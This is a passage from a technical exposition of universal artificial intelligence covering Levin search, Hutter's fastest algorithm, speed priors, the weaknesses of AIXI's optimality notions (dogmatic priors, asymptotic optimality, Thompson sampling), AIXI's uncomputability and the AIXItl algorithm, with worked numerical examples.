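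The diagonal argument shows that a dominating mixture must be slower than the members of its class, but not how much slower. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that takes, say, t² steps instead of t·2^l. Cryptography gives a strong reason to doubt that one exists. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient program (one whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the input) can reverse it except in a negligible fraction of cases. With such a function, a programmer can stretch a short secret key into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips. The generator with the key written into it is a short, fast program for that sequence, so the time-limited mixture would learn to predict it. An efficient way to compute the mixture would therefore distinguish the sequence from coin flips, which is impossible if one-way functions exist.

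*Learning with Simulators* (2026) says that being able to compute such a time-limited universal distribution efficiently is roughly equivalent to one-way functions not existing. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) relies on a similar equivalence for universal extrapolation, which means continuing a string as a random time-limited program would. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

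Prediction under a time limit is difficult partly because a random program has to reproduce all the past data before its next symbol counts as a prediction. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives a method that lets the program read past data as an extra input. The method runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee covers most strings and positions, not all. Giving the program the entire past also does not by itself ensure that it extrapolates correctly.

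### Levin search

Running every program for the same time is wasteful if some programs are much more likely to succeed. Leonid Levin found a better schedule for problems whose answers are easy to check. Factoring is an example, since finding the factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. In 1973 Levin announced in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term.

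The algorithm works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps and checks each answer produced. A 3-bit program that needs 8 steps and a 5-bit program that needs 2 steps both finish in phase 6. In general, a program finishes in the phase given by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. An answer's Kt complexity is the smallest such sum among the programs that produce it, so the search reaches answers in order of Kt.

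If a program p solves the problem, Levin search solves it in at most about 2^|p| times the time needed to run p and check its answer. This factor counts as a constant because it does not depend on the input. If running p and checking its answer takes 1,000 steps, the bound is about 10^12 steps when p is 30 bits long and about 10^33 steps when p is 100 bits long.

Levin search applies to prediction because finding a short, fast program that prints the data is also a search problem with an easy check, which is to run the program and compare its output with the data. Levin search will find such a program if one exists, but the search time doubles with each additional bit of the program's length.

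Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that the constant has to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees but can prove theorems, which suggests to Levin that they contain a fairly efficient universal method of guessing. He leaves open whether every algorithm for a problem such as coloring graphs with three colors can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of graphs. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, shows that unless P = NP (every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve), the slowdown of any universal search must grow faster than polynomially with the length of the program it is compared with. The two positions are compatible because a search method could have a small constant for the programs people need, even if the constant is exponential for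 programs in general.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search is useless when checking an answer is as hard as finding it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the checking of answers with a search for proofs. The algorithm starts from any program that computes the desired function, however slowly, and divides its time among three processes:

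- A tenth goes to listing all proofs in a formal system. When a proof shows that some program p computes the same function within a time bound t_p, the algorithm adds p and its bound to a list.
- Another tenth goes to calculating the listed time bounds for the input x.
- The other eight tenths go to running the program with the lowest bound so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time.

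For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot(\text{time to calculate }t_p(x))+c_p.$$

The factor of 5 comes from the third process. The first run long enough for p to finish takes at most 2t_p(x) steps, and all the runs up to that point add up to at most 4t_p(x). Since this process gets 80% of the time, the total time is at most 5t_p(x).

Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster known method takes a constant times n^2.81. If a method existed that provably took d·n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would take at most 5d·n² log n steps plus a constant, even if nobody had discovered that method.

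That constant makes the algorithm impractical. The number c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and d_p with the combined length of the program and its time bound. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, Hutter's estimate of c_p exceeds 10^300 steps. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes them there is a much faster one. Hutter's algorithm doesn't contradict this theorem because it considers only programs with a proof of correctness.

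We could apply this algorithm to the time-limited mixture. On long enough inputs, it would then be nearly as fast as the fastest program that provably makes the same predictions and has an easily calculated time bound. It would still fail on the sequences from the diagonal argument, because any program that makes those predictions fails on them.

### Speed priors

A designer who uses a fixed time limit must choose it in advance. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) illustrate this in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* with a mixture that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. Each of Vovk's hypotheses is a program whose length may grow with the logarithm of the data's length, n, and whose running time may grow as a chosen polynomial in n. There are only n² programs of 2 log₂ n bits, so if each takes n³ steps, the mixture takes about n⁵ steps, which is still polynomial. However, the mixture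 has no guarantee for hypotheses that need more than n³ steps.

A speed prior sets no limit and instead gives slow programs less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the original one, S_Fast, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, using a random procedure. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, allow 2^i steps of computation. Then run a universal machine, toss the coin for each program bit that it reads, and halve the time allowance after each bit. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant, S_Kt, that divides each program's usual weight by its running time:

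$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Dominance still holds in a weaker form, because the fraction a program contributes now shrinks as its running time grows. If a program p prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps, S_Kt loses at most |p| + 2 log₂ n bits on those symbols. For a 100-bit program and a million symbols, this bound is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's M.

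The two speed priors have different strengths. In the table, ℓ is a program's length, t is its running time, and n is the number of symbols.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | About 2^(−2ℓ)/t | 2^(−ℓ)/t |
| Errors on a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | Of order log n | Of order log n |
| Extra loss on random data from an efficiently computable source | No useful bound known | At most of order √(n log n) |
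| Time to approximate the prior on any string | At most exponential in n | At most doubly exponential in n |
| Time to approximate it along a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | At most exponential |

The bound for random data assumes a loss between 0 and 1 per symbol, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The extra loss per symbol still goes to zero, since √(n log n) grows more slowly than n. The proof fails for S_Fast because that prior counts program length twice. A program that prints n particular coin flips needs about n bits, so S_Fast gives it a weight of about 2^(−2n), and the bound allows roughly n extra bits of loss. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound exists in this case.

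The algorithm for approximating S_Fast runs the phases of Levin search until the remaining phases can add only a small fraction to the total. This takes about 2n phases for the least probable strings, or roughly 2^(2n) steps. S_Kt is harder to approximate because long programs that finish quickly can together add a substantial amount. Each of the 2^k programs of k bits has a weight of up to 2^(−k)/k, so together they could contribute 1/k. The number of phases therefore grows exponentially with n. For some strings of ten symbols, the algorithm takes more than 10^600 steps.

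Neither prior has a polynomial-time approximation that is accurate on every string, by the same diagonal argument as before. If S_Kt had one, a program could use it to print, in polynomial time, a sequence in which each symbol is the one the approximation rates less probable. The predictor would then be wrong on every symbol, but the loss bound limits it to about log n errors on such a sequence.

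This is consistent with the polynomial running time of S_Fast in the last row of the table, because the polynomial depends on the sequence. If a program p prints n symbols in f(n) steps, approximating S_Fast on the observed symbols takes about 2^(2|p|)·f(n) log n steps. For a 50-bit program, 2^(2|p|) is about 10^30. Predicting takes longer because it also requires the probability of the symbol that the program would not print.

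### Slow regularities

Penalising running time changes which hypothesis gets the most weight. Suppose a 20-bit program takes n³ steps to print n symbols, a 60-bit program takes n steps, and both fit the data. Under M, the shorter program always has 2^40 times the weight of the longer one. S_Kt divides this advantage by n², so the faster program has more weight after about a million symbols. If the programs' outputs first differ at the two-millionth symbol, M gives more weight to the shorter program's prediction, while S_Kt gives more weight to the faster program's.

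A speed prior may take longer to learn a regularity that is slow to compute. If a 100-bit program takes n² steps to output n symbols, the loss bound for the speed prior S_Kt is at most about 120 errors in the first 1,000 symbols. If the program takes n^10 steps, the bound rises to about 200.

S_Kt may never learn some regularities because they take too long to compute. One example is a sequence whose nth symbol is the last bit of a 3n-bit number after 4^n applications of a fixed scrambling rule. A short program prints this sequence, so M makes at most a few hundred errors. Under S_Kt, that program's weight shrinks at least as fast as 4^(−n). Programs that contain a copy of the data have a combined weight of about 2^(−n), up to a polynomial factor, and they don't help predict the next symbol. The true program's share of the total weight therefore goes to zero. If no faster program captures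 any of the pattern, S_Kt never does better than guessing.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) calls the speed prior the most conservative of the priors it compares. Under the speed prior, a search that has gone a long time without finding a better compression of the data has approximately zero probability of finding one later.

Whether this is a good assumption depends on where the data come from. A physical process that produces one symbol per second cannot keep using 4^n steps for the nth symbol as n grows. But it may have far more computing power than the predictor, so the predictor may be too slow to compute regularities that the process generates quickly.

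Schmidhuber applied the prior to the universe itself, assuming that whatever computes the universe also has limited resources. He concluded that apparent randomness in physics, such as the timing of a neutron's decay, should come from a program that is both short and fast. Most physicists regard such events as truly random. The prediction is hard to refute, as Schmidhuber acknowledged, because the search for the program has no known upper limit on how long it might take.

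## In what sense AIXI is optimal

Dominance gives Solomonoff's M its guarantees as a predictor, but it doesn't ensure that AIXI acts well. A predictor observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a bad prior adds only a limited number of bits to its total loss. But an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, and if its prior keeps it from trying some action, it may never collect the data that would correct the prior. Theorists have proposed several definitions of optimality for AIXI, and most of them have serious weaknesses even when the agent has unlimited computation.

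All the definitions use the *value* of a policy, which is its expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Over an infinite future, later rewards have to count for less, or the total could be infinite. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of policy π in environment ν at time t is

$$V_\nu^\pi=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{E}\big[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots\big],$$

and V*_ν is the highest value that any policy achieves there. The agent's effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all of the weight. If γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of it.

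### Optimality relative to a prior

In these terms, AIXI's Bayes-optimality means having the highest possible value after every history in ξ, the mixture of all environments weighted by its prior w. Two other claims about AIXI amount to the same thing. A policy is *balanced Pareto optimal* if no other policy has a higher average value across environments, using the weights w. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments, is that same average:

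$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi=V_\xi^\pi.$$

Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the three notions coincide. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound of this intelligence measure. This is true by definition, so it is not additional evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

Ordinary *Pareto optimality* does without the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In this made-up example there are only two environments, A and B:

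| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Average with weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

Z is not Pareto optimal, because X does better in A and equally well in B. X and Y are both Pareto optimal, and the weights determine which has the higher average.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every other policy is too, including one that never does anything, if the class of environments contains all computable ones. Let Z be any policy, and suppose that some policy P did at least as well as Z in every environment and better in one. Then P and Z must choose different actions after some history that both could produce. Consider an environment that returns the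 percepts of that history whatever the agent does, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one Z chooses, and 0 forever otherwise. Z does better than P there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if Z is not, because its program needs only a finite history and one action.

The Legg-Hutter score ranks policies, but the ranking depends on the universal machine that supplies the weights. For any version of AIXI, we can construct an environment that gives reward 0 forever after the first action that version takes, and reward 1 forever after any other first action. A new mixture that gives this environment weight 0.99 and the original mixture weight 0.01 is still universal, because every environment keeps a positive weight. Under the new weights, this version of AIXI scores at most 0.01, while a policy with a different first action scores at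 least 0.99.

### The dogmatic prior

A bad prior can also control what AIXI does. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy π and build a "hell" environment around it. As long as the agent follows π, this environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ. After the first deviation, it pays 0 forever. The *dogmatic prior* combines the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,(\text{hell environment})+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

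Suppose an agent has a left lever that gives a reward of 0.3 on every pull and a right lever that would give 1. The policy π always pulls left, and ε is 0.05, so the hell environment starts with 20 times the weight of ξ. Pulling left cannot change this ratio, because both hypotheses assign the same probability to every result of pulling left. After a million left pulls, the agent still believes with probability 20/21 that pulling right leads to hell.

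By then ξ accurately predicts the left lever's reward, so the agent expects about 0.3 from continuing to pull it. Pulling right is worth 0 with probability 20/21 and at most 1 with probability 1/21, so its expected value is at most 0.048. The agent therefore pulls left forever and forgoes a reward of 0.7 per pull, although a single pull of the right lever would refute its belief. In general, an agent with this prior follows π as long as π's value under ξ is above ε.

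For any computable policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI performs almost identically to that policy in every environment. In a task that rewards correctly predicted bits, the choice of universal prior can make AIXI get only a third of the bits right, while flipping a coin would get half.

The same prior is harmless for prediction. Since ξ has weight 1/40 in ξ', the regret bound limits the extra loss of ξ' over ξ to log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, on any sequence of percepts. Changing the universal machine changes a predictor's loss by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter conclude that no such guarantee can hold for AIXI.

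Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. Requiring short translators to and from a reference machine does not exclude every dogmatic prior, and someone still has to choose the reference machine. For ε = 0.05, the dogmatic machine can run the reference machine's programs with about 5 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy π, but that description is short for a policy such as "always pull left".

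Another construction, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two actions. Its universal machine reads m extra random bits, one for each step, and each bit determines whether the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment. The agent's choices then make no difference to what it expects, so every policy is Bayes-optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss, since all its programs are longer than m bits.

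### What self-optimisation requires

Hutter's 2002 *self-optimising* theorem appears to give a guarantee that holds for any prior. It concerns the histories that some data-collecting policy produces in the true environment, and a policy's shortfall, which is the optimal value minus the policy's own value. If some other policy's shortfall on these histories goes to zero in every environment in the class, then AIXI's shortfall in the true environment goes to zero on them too.

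AIXI maximises average value under its current beliefs, so its average shortfall is at most that of any other policy. If another policy's shortfall vanishes in every environment, AIXI's average shortfall vanishes too. The true environment's weight in that average does not shrink to zero, so AIXI's shortfall there must also vanish.

Leike points out that this theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's 2005 book does not state explicitly where the histories come from. A different agent may have produced them. If that agent regularly pulled the right lever, AIXI would learn from the record that the lever is safe, even with a dogmatic prior. The theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI would ever pull the lever without such a record.

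Meulemans and colleagues list Pareto optimality and self-optimisation among AIXI's optimality results. But in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter note that no policy meets the condition for self-optimisation.

Some smaller classes do meet it. One consists of finite-state environments where the agent can always return to any state and the next percept depends only on the current state and action. If the effective horizon also grows with time, an agent can explore such an environment from scratch in a vanishing fraction of its horizon. The Bayes-optimal agent for this class then converges to optimal behavior on its own histories. With a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can still prevent this convergence.

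### Why AIXI stops exploring

Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two standards that do not depend on the prior. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if V* − V^π goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, but only on a vanishing fraction of steps.

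Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not meet the weak standard, whatever universal prior it uses, which disproved a conjecture of Hutter's. In Leike's version of the proof, the agent gets a reward of 1/2 whenever it stays where it is. To explore, it must walk for almost a whole effective horizon without any reward.

Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so at the start of a late walk it would expect almost no reward. But this environment is deterministic and has matched every observation so far, so its posterior weight is still at least its prior weight w. Staying put would earn 1/2 there, so the best available policy has an expected value of at least w/2. For w = 2^(−20), this is about one in two million. Once the expected value of exploring falls below that amount, AIXI never explores again.

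Another environment could behave identically until AIXI stops exploring, and then start giving a reward of 1 for exploring. AIXI never explores again, so it never observes the change, and its value stays 1/2 below the optimum forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Stopping is reasonable under AIXI's own beliefs, because exploring is certain to lose reward now and has only a small expected benefit.

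No deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing long runs of "down", since each run lowers its value by a fixed amount. If γ = 0.99, there is a time after which it never plays "down" 29 times in a row. In a second environment, playing "down" 29 times in a row after that time makes every further "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never discovers this reward, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

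No deterministic computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. The proof that AIXI is uncomputable uses an environment that contains a copy of the policy and rewards only actions that differ from the copy's. In that environment the policy earns nothing, while the optimum is 1. A randomised program also fails if the environment can compute its action probabilities, because the environment can then reward whichever action is less likely, and the program earns about 1/2 or less.

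### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

An agent can reach some of these standards if it explores more than AIXI would. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, normally acts like AIXI, but when the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, it spends a whole effective horizon gathering as much information as it can. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring but spends a shrinking share of its time on it.

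BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Deterministic policies need some such condition. If the weight of the reward at step k is 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent of age t gives half its remaining weight to rewards beyond age 2t. Exploring for a whole horizon then takes time proportional to the agent's age, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal under this discounting.

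Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores by acting on randomly chosen hypotheses. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study this version:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probability equal to the agent's current belief in it.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
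3. Update the beliefs on everything observed and repeat.

In the lever example, suppose the agent gives probability 0.01 to an environment in which the right lever pays 1. About once in 100 rounds, it draws that environment and pulls right. The probability of not drawing it in 1,000 rounds is about 1 in 23,000. AIXI with the same beliefs would never pull right, because it averages over all the hypotheses before it acts.

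If a sampled environment predicts too much reward, the agent receives less than expected and its belief in that environment falls. If the environment predicts too little, the agent may not notice while acting on it, but it will when it samples a better hypothesis and receives more reward than the first environment predicted. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent is *asymptotically optimal in mean*, which means that the expected difference between the optimal value and the agent's own goes to zero over time in every environment in the class. The result holds for any discount function with a finite sum.

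| Standard | What must go to zero | Large mistakes it allows forever | Agents that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall, with probability 1 | None | Inq, if the horizon is bounded |
| In mean | The expected shortfall | Those whose probability shrinks to zero | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | The average shortfall over time, with probability 1 | Those on a vanishing fraction of steps | BayesExp, if the horizon grows slowly enough |

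Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits to a sampled policy even when turning back would be better. In an example from Leike and colleagues, exploring takes two steps. The agent explores infinitely often, and with γ = 0.5, its value is at least 0.125 below the optimum halfway through each exploration.

They left open whether any randomising agent could meet the strong standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents Inq, an uncomputable randomising agent that meets it when the horizon is bounded. The up-and-down argument doesn't apply to an agent that explores at random, because such an agent need not stop exploring by any fixed time.

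AIQI, the universal agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), explores even more simply, by acting at random on a small fraction of steps. On all other steps, it picks the action with the highest predicted future reward, which it estimates from its past experience without a model of the environment. Kim and Lee prove that its shortfall eventually stays within any chosen ε with probability 1, provided that its class of predictors includes the correct one for its own behavior. A reflective oracle can ensure that this condition holds.

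This guarantee holds only in the limit. For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and two actions, the theorem allows at most one random step in 10,000, and the proof applies only once a measure of prediction error has fallen below 10^(−1,680). AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from another agent's data, because it would estimate the reward that agent's behavior earns rather than the reward AIQI itself could earn.

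### Traps and the cost of exploring

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current position. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that an agent in a trap can still be optimal by this standard, because the best policy from inside the trap does just as poorly. An agent that destroys itself on the first step satisfies strong asymptotic optimality, since every policy earns 0 from then on.

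Leike and colleagues observe that asymptotic optimality also requires an agent to explore every trap, because a trap might contain a hidden reward. If the right lever did lead to hell, Thompson sampling would eventually pull it, while AIXI with the dogmatic prior would be correct to refuse. Even with unlimited computation, an agent cannot know in advance which levers are safe to test.

A stronger guarantee holds if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. An environment is *recoverable* if an agent that has followed the worst policy can switch to the best one and regain almost all of the lost value, with the remaining loss going to zero over time. Leike and colleagues prove that in recoverable environments, under some conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss of reward per step relative to following the best policy from the beginning goes to zero.

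Over a limited period, Thompson sampling can still do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose that one lever always gives a reward of 0.95, and that exactly one of 1,000 others always gives 1 while the rest give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 pulls the reliable lever every time, and over 1,000 pulls it earns 50 less than the best lever would give. Thompson sampling, if it draws a new hypothesis after each pull, tries about 500 levers that give nothing before it finds the best one. AIXI's limited exploration is a fault by asymptotic standards, but here it earns about 450 more units of reward than Thompson sampling.

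### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* identifies two difficulties, environments that may end and ties between actions. Some versions of AIXI avoid one or both.

Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.5. A program that estimates their values may put one slightly ahead after an hour, the other after two hours, and keep switching forever. Both estimates converge, but the program's choice never settles, although either action would be fine.

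An ε-optimal agent can keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by a fixed margin. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the choice stops changing, and the chosen action is nearly the best. Small losses at every step add up, so the margin must be smaller than ε. With γ = 0.99, losing 0.001 at each choice can lower the policy's value by 0.1. Leike and Hutter also show that ε can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate.

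The second difficulty is that AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so with some probability it produces no next percept. AIXI's original, *iterative* value function adds up the rewards until time m, multiplies the total by the probability of the history up to m, and takes the limit as m goes to infinity. Rewards therefore count only if the environment never ends. The *recursive* value function multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it, so rewards count even if the environment ends later.

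In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, say 0.01, after which the environment continues forever but gives no further reward. An agent with the iterative value function chooses the 0.01, because that function assigns no value to the reward of 1. With the recursive value function, the agent chooses the reward of 1.

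The recursive version is also easier to compute. Rewards are never negative, so adding future steps can only raise the estimated total, and a program can approach it from below. Dividing by the probability of the history so far gives a limit-computable value. The iterative total can fall as m grows, because the mixture keeps losing probability. Its definition then needs one limit inside another, so a program generally can't produce a single sequence of guesses that converges to it.

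Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether the missing probability is a chance of death or represents ignorance, because some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They know of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of death. The recursive value function makes sense under either reading. If the missing probability represents ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case, a future reward of 0.

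The next table gives the main results. "One level above" means limit-computable by a machine with a device that solves the halting problem, and "two levels above" means that a still stronger device is needed.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with iterative value and an infinite horizon | At most two levels above limit-computable | At most one level above |
| AIXI with iterative value and a finite lifetime | At most one level above | Limit-computable |
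| AIXI with recursive value and either horizon | At most one level above | Limit-computable |
| An agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |

For some universal machines, neither entry in the first row is limit-computable. In the next two rows, the exact entries are only upper bounds. Leike and Hutter prove that ties can prevent an optimal policy from being limit-computable in certain known environments that may end. However, they prove only that AIXI with recursive value is not computable.

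The last row shows how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. The problem in that row is computable but still far from practical to solve. With two actions, four possible percepts and γ = 0.99, a complete search over 459 steps covers about 10^414 histories.

### What "approximate AIXI" can mean

A program might approximate AIXI by getting nearly the same Legg-Hutter score. Leike and Hutter point out that a computable policy can get as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early actions in a table. With γ = 0.99, storing the first 459 actions brings the score within 0.01 of the maximum, whatever the program does afterwards. If there are four possible percepts, the table needs about 10^276 entries, and no general procedure can fill in such tables exactly. For any computable policy and any ε > 0, some dogmatic prior puts the policy's score within ε of the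 maximum, so a score close to AIXI's means little until we know which prior AIXI is using.

The limit-computable version approximates AIXI's choices instead. For any given history, its recommended action eventually settles on one that is nearly optimal under the chosen prior. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that, with the right algorithms, more computation in principle improves the intelligence score. This version need not improve steadily, because its later guesses can be worse than earlier ones, as with approximations of M's predictions.

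As with M, anyone using this algorithm has to stop it at some point, which leaves a computable policy that some computable environment can defeat. But Leike considers this cut-off version simpler than AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant, and notes that, unlike AIXItl, it converges to AIXI as the time limit grows.

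## AIXItl: choosing among programs that provably do not overrate themselves

AIXItl is Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, named for its limits on time (t) and program length (l). Hutter first described it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He wanted an agent at least as intelligent as every program that is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps to choose an action. Ideally the agent would also need only t steps, but Hutter suspected that no such agent exists, just as no computable measure dominates all the others. He settled for about 2^l·t steps, which is enough to run every program of up to l bits and act on the best answer, though the hard part is deciding which answer is best.

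### Comparing policies instead of environments

Hutter first tried giving AIXI a time-limited mixture, which keeps only the environment programs within the length limit l and the time limit t. The agent then plans by averaging over every possible future. With two actions, four percepts and ten steps of planning, there are 8^10 futures, so choosing each action takes about a billion times 2^l·t computation steps.

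In return, Hutter expected this agent to do at least as well as agents that know their environment and plan by exhaustive search. He considered that guarantee useless in practice. In chess, those agents search every line of play, and a program that does this in a reasonable time plays very badly. Good chess programs take shortcuts, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

AIXItl searches through policies instead. A candidate can be any program that reads the history and chooses an action, by whatever method, and it can store information from one cycle to the next. The limits t and l apply only to these candidates. AIXItl still evaluates them by their expected reward under the full mixture, which includes environments whose programs are far longer and slower than any candidate.

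*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes AIXItl as limiting the length of the environment's description, which fits Hutter's first attempt better than his final algorithm. The paper proposes UCAI, a family of agents with no length limit. UCAI also replaces the time limit with a programming language in which every program halts, which admits more environments than any fixed time limit. But no such language can express every computable environment, by the diagonal argument.

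### Why each claim needs a proof

The value of a policy p from the current cycle k to the final cycle m is

$$V^p=\sum_{q\text{ fits the history}}2^{-|q|}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m),$$

where the rewards are those that p would collect from environment program q. Hutter leaves out the usual division by the total weight of the programs that fit, because it is the same for every policy.

No program can compute V^p exactly, so each candidate must output its own estimate w, called its *claim*, along with its action. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim. Without a check on the claims, a very short program could output an enormous number in every cycle and control the agent forever.

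Hutter calls a program a *valid approximation* if its claim never exceeds its value, in any cycle and after any history. AIXItl can't test this by calculating the value, so it requires a formal proof that the program is a valid approximation.

Such proofs exist because rewards are never negative. A candidate can run a few environment programs for a limited time, keep those that reproduce the history, simulate its own future actions in them, and add up the weighted rewards. Anything it left out could only have raised the total, so its claim is valid by construction. A candidate that cannot justify a positive rating can output 0.

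In the earlier example with the actions "safe" and "try", suppose one cycle remains and two environment programs fit the history, with weights 1/4 and 1/8. "Safe" earns 0.4 under either program, so its value is 0.4 × 3/8 = 0.15. "Try" earns 1 under the second program only, so its value is 0.125. A candidate that plays "safe" can claim 0.15 if it has time to run both programs, but only 0.1 if it has time to run just the first.

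A proof can also let a candidate count environment programs that it has no time to run. Suppose a 100-bit program calculates the digits of π slowly, and a 500-bit program calculates them quickly. A candidate that relied on the fast program alone would have to multiply the expected reward by 2^(−500). If its proof of validity also shows that the two programs print the same digits, it can multiply by 2^(−100) instead. A time-limited mixture would drop the slow program.

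### The algorithm

AIXItl has a third limit, l_P, on the length of proofs. Its first three steps happen only once:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a proof, in a fixed formal system, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it has not answered within t steps in some cycle, stop it, set its claim to 0 and pick an arbitrary action for it.
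4. In each cycle, give every program the history so far and collect its action and its claim.
5. Take the action with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

The history in step 4 includes the actions AIXItl took, which may differ from the ones a given candidate proposed. AIXItl keeps candidates whose proposals it did not follow, because one of them may have the best proposal in a later cycle.

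### The theorem and what it costs

Hutter's theorem uses a special order relation. One program is *effectively more or equally intelligent* than another if its claim is at least as high in every cycle and after every history. The theorem states that AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than every program that

- is at most l bits long,
- takes at most t steps per cycle, and
- has a proof of validity of at most l_P bits.

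The proof is immediate. Every such program is on AIXItl's list, and AIXItl's own claim is the highest on the list.

The next table gives the computational requirements, with an example in which l = 100, t = 10^9, l_P = 1,000 and the constant factors are 1.

| | Order of magnitude | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search, once | l_P²·2^(l_P) steps | About 10^307 steps |
| Choosing each action | 2^l·t steps | About 10^39 steps |
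| AIXItl's own length | log(l·t·l_P) bits | Fixed code plus about 47 bits for the limits |

A limit of 100 bits allows about 10^30 programs. A computer running a billion billion steps per second would need about 2,000 times the age of the universe to choose one action. The proof search would take as long as choosing 10^268 actions. Hutter notes that the search will typically take up most of the total time, because a proof about a program has to mention the program and is usually much longer than the program itself.

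*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, a shorter account of the algorithm, compares the factor 2^l to the one in Levin search. Researchers had successfully applied Levin search to several problems, so the paper suggests that AIXItl might run in toy environments. Removing the factor 2^l without losing universality would probably be very difficult.

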